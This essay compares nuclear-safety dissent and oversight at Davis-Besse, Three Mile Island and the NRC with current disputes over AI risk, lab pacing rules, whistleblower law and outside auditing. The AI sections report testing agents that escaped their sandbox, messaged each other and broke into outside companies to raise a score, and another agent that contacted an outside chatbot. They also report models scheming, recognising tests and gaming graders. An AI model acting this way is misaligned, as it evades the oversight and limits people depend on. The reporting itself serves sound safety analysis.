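The best-known warnings came from an incident on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a new plant near Toledo, Ohio, built by the vendor Babcock & Wilcox. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, recalls it in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, which normally carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam but then failed to close.

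The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank partly full of steam that keeps the rest of the cooling system under pressure. Operators use the water level in this tank to judge how much water is in the whole system. With the valve stuck open, the level misled them:

1. Steam escaped through the valve and the pressure fell.
2. Water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer.
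3. The level in the pressurizer therefore rose while the system as a whole was losing water.
4. The operators, whose training had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, turned off the emergency pumps.

After about twenty minutes they noticed the open valve and blocked it. The reactor had been running at only 9% power and suffered no serious harm.

Bert Dunn managed the group at Babcock & Wilcox that analysed emergency cooling. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) told the company's licensing manager, James Taylor, it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same mistake at full power would have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He blamed the instructions because the company had not told operators enough about recovering from a leak. He wanted operators to turn off the high-pressure pumps in only two situations. The first was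 when the low-pressure pumps had, for ten minutes, steadily delivered more water than the high-pressure pumps could. The second was when the system was back to its normal pressure of 2,200 pounds per square inch or slightly more, and its hottest water was no warmer than usual, at 605 or 630°F depending on the plant. Water at that pressure boils at about 650°F, so the second condition ensured that the pipes held water and not a mixture of water and steam.

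Dunn called it "a very serious matter" and copied the memo to ten people. One of them, Joseph Kelly, had raised the same point the previous November and got little response. The customer service staff had a real objection, which was that pumps left running too long could fill the pressurizer. Without a cushion of steam, the pressure might then rise sharply and damage the system. Dunn revised his rule a week later to meet some of their concerns. In August 1978 a service manager asked another section to settle the question. That section was slow to answer, and the company had sent its customers nothing by the following March.

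Carlyle Michelson reached a similar conclusion by calculation. He worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, and advised the ACRS part-time. Michelson studied very small leaks in Babcock & Wilcox plants and warned in 1977 that the pressurizer level was a poor guide to the amount of water in the system, so operators might turn off the pumps too early. He showed his work to an ACRS member and an NRC staff reviewer. In January 1978 the NRC staff wrote an internal memo making the point about operators but did not send it to the plants. Babcock & Wilcox received Michelson's report that spring and took about nine months to reply.

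James Creswell, an NRC inspector in the Chicago office who was looking into Davis-Besse, thought that neither the utility nor the NRC had properly followed up the plant's early incidents. He pressed the matter with his superiors for about a year, then bypassed them and met two of the commissioners, Peter Bradford and John Ahearne, on 22 March 1979.

| Warning | Who received it | How long it waited | Where it stopped |
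|---|---|---|---|
| Hanauer on small containments, 1972 | Nine AEC officials | Five days for Hendrie's reply, about six years for a published technical one | Among the senior licensing staff |
| Engineers who resigned, 1976 | The press and Congress | Weeks | The NRC studied the problems but kept the plants running |
| Michelson on small leaks, 1977 | An ACRS member, the NRC staff and Babcock & Wilcox | About nine months at the vendor | Before any plant operator saw it |
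| Dunn on turning off the pumps, 1978 | Taylor and ten colleagues | Over thirteen months | Between two departments at Babcock & Wilcox |
| Creswell on Davis-Besse, 1978–1979 | His superiors, then two commissioners | About a year | It reached the commissioners six days before the accident |

### The accident it matched

Early on 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, lost the water supply to its steam generators. The relief valve stuck open, as at Davis-Besse. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically within about two minutes, but when the operators saw the pressurizer filling, they cut the pumps' flow to a fraction of what it had been.

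This was almost exactly what Dunn had described, but two differences made it worse. The reactor had been at 97% power, more than ten times the level at Davis-Besse, so it produced far more decay heat. And nobody blocked the valve for more than two hours. By then much of the core was uncovered, and about half of it eventually melted.

Within two weeks the NRC ordered the owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants to keep the emergency pumps on unless the low-pressure pumps had taken over or the water was at least 50°F below boiling. These were essentially Dunn's two conditions. That autumn the agency investigated whether the company had broken the rule requiring vendors to report safety defects, according to the NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*.

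### The warnings that nobody remembers

We know about Dunn's memo because a presidential commission searched the company's files after the accident and printed it, and nobody does such a search at a plant where nothing went wrong. To judge whether the company was negligent, we would need to know how many other urgent memos its managers received that year and how many were mistaken. Nobody seems to have made such a count for Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC or the industry.

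A letter that the ACRS sent about Three Mile Island in July 1969 illustrates the problem. Hanauer, then the committee's chairman, had signed it, and NRC investigators questioned him about it in his deposition. Its eleven technical paragraphs covered subjects including aircraft crashes, floods, loose parts, the tendons in the containment wall and a failed scram. One paragraph was about hydrogen from overheated cladding collecting in the containment. Hanauer testified that this happened in 1979 "almost precisely as predicted", and that the hydrogen burned. But hydrogen had also collected inside the cooling system, which none of the reviewers had foreseen.

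The hydrogen paragraph was one concern among many, and a reader in 1969 had no obvious way to pick it out. Quoting it alone could make the committee look prophetic and the AEC unwilling to listen. A warning about a rare event can be sound even if the event never happens, so the other concerns were not unfounded just because no aircraft hit the plant in its first months. This makes warnings very hard to score afterwards, even with complete files. Indian Point's two large reactors ran until 2020 and 2021 without the disaster Pollard feared, which counts somewhat against him, but their owners also made many changes in the meantime.

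Managers could have judged beforehand how much harm they would do by acting on a warning that turned out to be wrong. Hendrie thought the harm from adopting Hanauer's idea would be enormous. Dunn was asking only for a page of instructions to the owners of nine operating plants. Even if most memos like his were mistaken, the company could reasonably have settled each one within weeks. The objection about overfilling the pressurizer was a reason to do the analysis quickly and does not excuse leaving the question open for a year. Dunn could also point to an actual incident, which most people who write such warnings cannot.

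### The law of 1978 and the NRC's own procedure

In November 1978, before the accident, Congress made it illegal for nuclear plant owners and their contractors to fire or otherwise punish employees for taking part in NRC safety proceedings or helping to enforce the law. A worker had thirty days to complain to the Labor Department, which could order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay.

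The law clearly protected employees who went to the government, but federal courts in the 1980s disagreed about whether it protected those who, like Dunn, raised concerns only with a manager. Congress settled this in the employees' favour in 1992 and also gave them 180 days to file a complaint under the law. NRC employees had separate protection under the civil service law of 1978.

Legal protection would not have helped Dunn's memo, since nobody punished him for writing it. The memo failed because the company had no one whose job was to make two departments agree. Legal protection would not have helped Michelson either, since his report reached the right organisations and they did not act on it. Punishment was a more realistic worry for someone like Creswell, who went over his superiors' heads.

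The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created a procedure for its own staff to raise "differing professional opinions". The NRC dates the procedure to about 1976 and links it to technical concerns that some employees had raised in public. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, the agency first formalized it in 1980.

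The NRC's *Differing Views* describes two formal routes now open to employees who disagree. An employee who helps write or review a draft document can refuse to concur with it and explain why. Once the agency has adopted a position, any employee can submit a differing professional opinion, anonymously if they wish. Normally a panel of three reviews it, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal to the NRC's top staff official. Rosen and Colmar had no comparable route in 1972, when their objections became public through the release of internal documents.

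After the accident the NRC also set up a central office to analyse incident reports from every plant and made Michelson its first director. This addressed the problem after Davis-Besse, where the information existed but nobody was responsible for comparing it across plants. In June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at the Browns Ferry 3 reactor failed to go all the way in during a shutdown. The office's investigators traced the failure to water trapped in piping that many of the rods shared, the kind of common cause that Epler had warned about in 1969. The NRC closed the office in 1999 and divided its work among other offices.

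### Whether the staff use the channels

A procedure for dissent does little good if people are afraid to use it, and the survey evidence on this is mixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that 87% of its staff answered the Inspector General's 2009 survey and that results had improved since 2005 in all but one category. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* quotes later surveys in which the share of staff who felt unable to report a suspected violation of law, for fear of reprisal, rose every year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached 13%. Only 15% said they would be willing to raise a safety concern as a differing professional opinion, and 53% thought their colleagues would not use the non-concurrence process.

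The Union had been criticising the regulator since 1971 and picked the worst figures. The other 85% were also not necessarily afraid, since someone who can settle a disagreement by talking to a manager has no reason to file a formal opinion. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General also found that employees worried about "potential negative consequences" from using either channel and lacked confidence in senior management.

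People who had used the procedure were even unhappier. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes an internal report by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programmes for years and retired the same month. Utility Dive reported that in her 2016 survey of employees who had submitted differing opinions, every respondent described being excluded from work activities and missing promotions. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and some may have been in conflict with their managers before they filed anything. Still, colleagues hear these stories, and someone deciding whether to file will care more about them than about an agency-wide average. The NRC told Utility Dive that an open working environment was "critical to our success".

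The NRC reviewed the channels again that year. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 complaints and 200 suggestions from staff, managers and outsiders. Employees who had filed dissents mostly complained that the process was ineffective, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained about the time it took. He called this difference the project's biggest challenge. He recommended an ombudsman, quick initial reviews by respected experts, and letting managers close repeat complaints without a full panel if they raised nothing new.

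That last proposal would save a lot of work, and it would be safe if the earlier review had been thorough. But the manager who decides would also judge whether that review was thorough. Employees could still appeal, which helps, although someone who has lost once may not want to.

Harrison also reported wide agreement among those he interviewed that the number of dissents does not measure how well the process works, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. They thought the NRC should keep the procedure even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because it gives staff a formal answer. This is a decent reason to have it, but it does not show how often the dissenters were right. The agency's tracking records confirmed the complaints about delay but held no data on the others.

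In spring 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours new reactors, held a workshop and interviewed former commissioners, managers and staff. In its *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), Lutz and Cole grouped the results into five areas for reform, one of which covered differing opinions and the concurrence process. They also advised the NRC to break down the barriers between its offices so that all staff could understand the technical basis for a decision. Babcock & Wilcox had a similar need in 1978, when two of its departments could not agree on when to turn off a pump.

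## 2024–2026: how disputes over AI risk are being handled

The few companies that build the most capable AI systems also run most of the safety tests on them, so disagreements about the results tend to start among their own staff, as they did at the AEC. Several of these disputes became public in 2026, partly because the systems had begun to cause problems outside the companies.

The systems are language models. A company first trains a model to predict text (pretraining), then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers and actions that score well. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Researchers call a model aligned if it does what its developers intended.

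### Which claims anyone can test

Testers can give a model a goal, some tools and a chance to cheat, and record what it does. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a December 2024 study of six leading models. Several were capable of scheming, or secretly working against their developers' intentions, when testers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal. Such a test is good evidence about one model in one setting, but the strong push makes it hard to say how often the model would scheme in ordinary use.

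Some evidence about AI risk comes from incidents that testers did not plan. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models that it meant to keep off the internet. The agents found that they could write files to an internal software store, which they used to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they then broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on the test. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing.

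Nobody can safely test how a much more capable AI system would act once people could no longer stop it, because nobody could end the experiment if it acted badly. Researchers have to extrapolate from weaker models, which may behave differently when they detect a test. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. Reactor fuel tests don't have this problem, because a fuel rod heats up the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. A good result from an AI test may mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test, so bad results are easier to interpret.

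Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI lets some outside testers read it to look for signs that a model is hiding its abilities. Reading the reasoning helps only if it reflects what the model is really doing.

### Christiano's warning and the case against it

Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, where he invented the method of training models on human feedback. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

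A week later, Christiano told an interviewer that the risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) also reports his estimate of near 50% over three years if the companies take no proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would give only 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over three years. If both figures rest on the same assumptions, the risk has to rise to about 25% in each of the second and third years. But he also said the first year's risk would be well above 10% if companies raced ahead without precautions, so the assumptions may differ.

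His main reason is the speed of AI progress. He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year unless the industry slowed down, and he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. He also doubts the methods for controlling such a system. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his worry that training rewards high scores instead of real help, so models learn to game the grading. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

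Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks might take six to twelve months. If a rival could steal the algorithms, it would overtake a company that later slowed down for safety. He spoke as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view.

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treated an AI takeover as a speculative risk. They argued that powerful inventions take decades to spread through an economy, because organisations have to adapt to them and are slow to trust them with dangerous tasks. They also argued that people can limit what a system does through restricted access, monitoring and fail-safes, even if it is better than they are at many things. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions, in their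 view, would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it a position of power. In an earlier essay, they had argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is neither a record of similar events nor an accepted theory to base them on.

The events of July 2026 gave each side some support. The agents got through the kind of barrier that Narayanan and Kapoor were relying on, and acted outside the company without permission. But people noticed, stopped the agents and changed the barriers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. The rapid progress in mathematics counts against anyone who thought that capabilities would grow slowly, but the essay was mostly about how slowly people would put them to use. The main disagreement is whether a dangerous system would first have to spread through the economy or could do its damage from inside one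 company's computers.

### Pairing sceptics with worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute studied whether such disagreements shrink when people work through them together. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a project with 22 participants. One group consisted of AI specialists worried about the risk. The other group was sceptical of it and consisted mainly of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The groups read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

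| Forecast | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The first pair of estimates differs by a factor of about 170, and neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to a top crux would narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty. They concluded that the two groups understood each other's arguments reasonably well and differed mainly in their long-run expectations and their general view of how the world changes.

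The second row shows much more agreement, although it covers a wider range of harms and a longer period. Many of the sceptics thought AI could go very badly but it would take centuries, so part of the dispute was about timing.

The institute's larger tournament in 2022 allowed a small check on accuracy. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to trust the sceptics less about its speed. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a fast-improving system would turn against people, because nobody has been able to score forecasts on that question.

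### Who decides inside a company

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of the board, which includes Christiano, oversees the decision. Christiano stressed that he was not reporting the board's views, so outsiders do not know how many of the other members share his estimate.

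In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest category of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest model it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI itself wrote the framework, gathered the evidence and chose the length of the pause. Delaying its own training is good evidence that a commercial company takes such findings seriously, but it does not show that the company's tests catch most problems.

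In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Staff then use the model in their work before its release, and there it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarizes the procedure in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

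The document also describes a failure on 20 September. An agent in training exploited a badly configured network service and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone still has to decide to give that order.

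Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish a report of an incident. If staff disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The company also publishes a "system card" with test results when it releases one of its most advanced models. Outsiders get a good deal of information this way, but senior staff at the company decide which incidents the public hears about.

OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at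 each level of capability.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of his own on 30 November. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new top model to improve later ones, and it chose the length of both delays itself.

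### Employees' letters and their legal protection

In June 2024 thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, they said AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism, to set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and to let staff go public if those channels failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

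In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, AI workers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building advanced models. Amodei was among them. OpenAI agreed in a statement that the world might "at some point" need to pace AI, and offered to help (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

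So the signatories were hardly dissenting from their employers, and the condition in the request let people sign whether or not they thought the danger was close. The number of signatures shows wide support for having a brake on AI development, but not how many signatories would use it now. The letter also left that decision to the government. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

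Employees who disagree with their company have gained some legal protection since 2024. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

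This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on more general laws. The word "specific" could also limit who is protected. An employee who finds that a model can break out of its test environment has a specific danger to report, but one who thinks the company's whole approach to alignment will fail with a stronger model may not, even though experts disagree most about that issue.

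From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects more kinds of workers than California does, including contractors and job applicants, but they need reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach, and a danger that breaks no rule may not qualify. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover reports of dangers to public safety as well as of violations, and let workers complain to the Labor Department, much as nuclear workers have been able to since 1978. It would also prevent employment contracts from waiving those rights.

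### What outside reviewers may publish

Companies also invite outsiders to check their work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes extracts from the company's contracts with these testers. Testers sign confidentiality agreements and need OpenAI's written approval for anything they want to publish. OpenAI says it reviews the text for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results.

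METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked under a similar condition when it reviewed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information on how the company used and monitored AI. METR sent each company a private report, then wrote a public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

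There are good reasons for these deletions. A public account of how to get past a safeguard would help attackers, and no company would show its unreleased models to a reviewer who might describe them to competitors. But a reader cannot tell whether a fact was removed because it was a trade secret or because it was embarrassing. It would help if reviewers stated whether they think the deletions change the conclusions.

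In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its Claude models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but recorded disagreements with parts of the argument. This is more useful than a simple endorsement because readers can see which steps a qualified outsider found weak.

The newest arrangement puts outside reviewers inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded reviewers. They work on site under rules that cover dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and says that the evaluators will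 report incidents and verify safety practices. Reviewers who can talk to staff could learn of disagreements that test results would not reveal, but at both companies they are there by invitation.

### The dispute over perplexity

A rule to slow down when models become dangerous is hard to apply if experts disagree about when that is. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a numerical criterion based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next fragment of a text it has not seen, so a perplexity of 2 is like guessing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

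Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on loss, a measure of prediction error, and on other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could monitor its models well enough. He also published the loss of OpenAI's models on internal code that the company had kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which models began to solve open mathematical problems. He placed the next jump in capability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which pretraining might reach as early as 2027. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from 2.7 to 2.1 and would be about 2 at the next jump.

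Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

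Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A company can change its loss figure by changing how it trains or tests a model. And a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. The figures below, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from his article, illustrate the first drawback.

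| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores below o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

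A model's loss per fragment depends on how the company divides the code it is tested on. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 700 and the company divides the file into 1,000 fragments, giving a loss of 0.70 per fragment. If the company uses larger fragments and needs only 900, the total may hardly change, but the loss per fragment rises to about 0.78, making the same model look much weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also raises this problem and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Each company also measures loss on its own private code. Kaplan says that outsiders can compare how fast two companies' curves fall, but not the numbers themselves, so a shared limit of 0.70 would mean something different at each company.

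In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much a cap would achieve by studying models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability still grew about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% range 35 to 75%). If the same holds at the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably spend more on everything else.

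The objections weaken the case for perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too. Halving the speed of progress would also matter a lot if the companies used the extra time well. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and to build limits around. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger but easier to dispute than a single number, and a model that recognises tests could deliberately do badly on some of them.

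Kaplan also proposed embedded evaluators and independent testers, which neither of OpenAI's essays had mentioned. Without them, each company would check its own compliance with the limit, using code that nobody else can see.

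## Which reactor procedures could help settle AI risk disputes

At least six procedures from the reactor disputes have plausible counterparts in AI. Only experiments could show whether emergency cooling worked, but the procedures affected how well people made decisions while they waited for the results.

### A separate judge, open questioning and published dissent

The AEC both promoted reactors and judged their safety, and its commissioners approved the Fermi permit and shelved the WASH-740 update when safety findings threatened their plans. AI companies also promote their own models and judge their safety. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them,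 without a person guiding each step. OpenAI both set this threshold and decided that Astra had crossed it.

A separate regulator would improve on this only if it could get its own evidence. The AEC's regulatory staff could ask for experiments, but Milton Shaw's division chose which ones to fund. The NRC, which replaced the AEC as regulator in 1975, did not have to promote reactors, yet it never sent the plants its own staff's warning about turning off the emergency pumps. So an AI regulator would need its own specialists, the right to order tests and the power to refuse permission.

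Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. He had already admitted the weakness of self-reporting, saying that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

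In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose relying mainly on private auditors with access to a company's models, records and staff. The auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Another body would audit them and could withdraw their accreditation. At the highest of four levels of assurance, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit would depend partly on trusting what the company says.

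Public questioning of insiders was the most productive part of the 1972 cooling hearing. Dissenting engineers explained their objections on the record, and the regulatory staff later tightened its limits. Employees who doubt their AI company's safety argument could likewise answer questions from outside experts who had read the same internal documents. The documents are essential, because without the AEC's memos the intervenors would hardly have known whom to question or what to ask. Employees would also need legal protection for honest judgements about future systems, and California's law may not provide it.

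Some sessions would have to be private for security reasons, and all would have to be short. The cooling hearing lasted eighteen months, by which time an AI company would probably have replaced the model in dispute. A week of questions about one disputed claim is more realistic than a review of everything the company does.

Publishing minority opinions takes less effort. The ACRS's 1956 letter on the Fermi reactor did not disclose that some members were 95% confident of a good outcome and others only 50%. The Lewis report, by contrast, showed exactly where Frank von Hippel disagreed with his colleagues. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could publish its vote on each model, along with any dissent.

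For this to work, the group would have to publish the dissent with the decision, and nobody should edit the main text after the dissenters have signed. Each dissenter should also name the claim they reject, estimate a probability and say what evidence would change their mind. Otherwise readers will have the same problem as with the ACRS's 1969 letter on Three Mile Island, where the warning about hydrogen was one of many. *Frontier AI Auditing* could have used such a procedure. It lists more than forty authors and says that those other than Brundage do not necessarily endorse every claim, so readers cannot tell who disagreed with what.

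### Cautious assumptions and temporary limits

The 1973 cooling rule required engineers who disagreed about how much emergency water would reach the core to use the same pessimistic figure and meet the same temperature limit. The LOFT tests later suggested that the rule had left a comfortable safety margin. An AI regulator could similarly require companies to assume that a model will do in real use anything it has done even once in testing. The regulator could then limit what such a model may access.

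This works only if experts agree which assumption is the cautious one. In a reactor, assuming less water always makes the calculated core hotter. With AI, the cautious assumption depends on the question. Assuming that a model is very capable is cautious when judging whether it could break out of its test environment, but optimistic when the company is relying on it to find faults in its successor. The limit also has to be hard to evade. Jared Kaplan objected to using perplexity partly because it would not meet this requirement.

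Temporary limits were less successful. The interim criteria of 1971 let plants keep running, some at slightly lower power, while research continued. But the main experiment was years late, and the delay had no consequences for the plant owners.

Anthropic has set itself a temporary limit of waiting 14 days before a new top model helps to improve later ones. The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

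Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that self-improvement, once it takes off, might run through six more generations of models, and the waits would then total only 84 days. The bigger problem is that the wait, as Häggström quotes the promise, ends on a fixed day whatever anyone has found. A better limit would name an experiment and a deadline, and would stay in force or get stricter if the experiment was late. The company would then have a reason to finish the experiment, which reactor vendors never had with LOFT.

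### Reviewing estimates, and making them in the first place

Harold Lewis's committee endorsed the method of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study but rejected its claimed precision, and the NRC acted on both findings. METR has done a broadly similar review of Anthropic's sabotage report. Such reviews need an estimate to examine, access to the full calculations, both critics and supporters on the panel, and a sponsor willing to withdraw a bad number. Lewis's committee could criticize how the study averaged its control-rod figures because the study had published that calculation. Reviewers have much less to check when a company only calls a risk "low".

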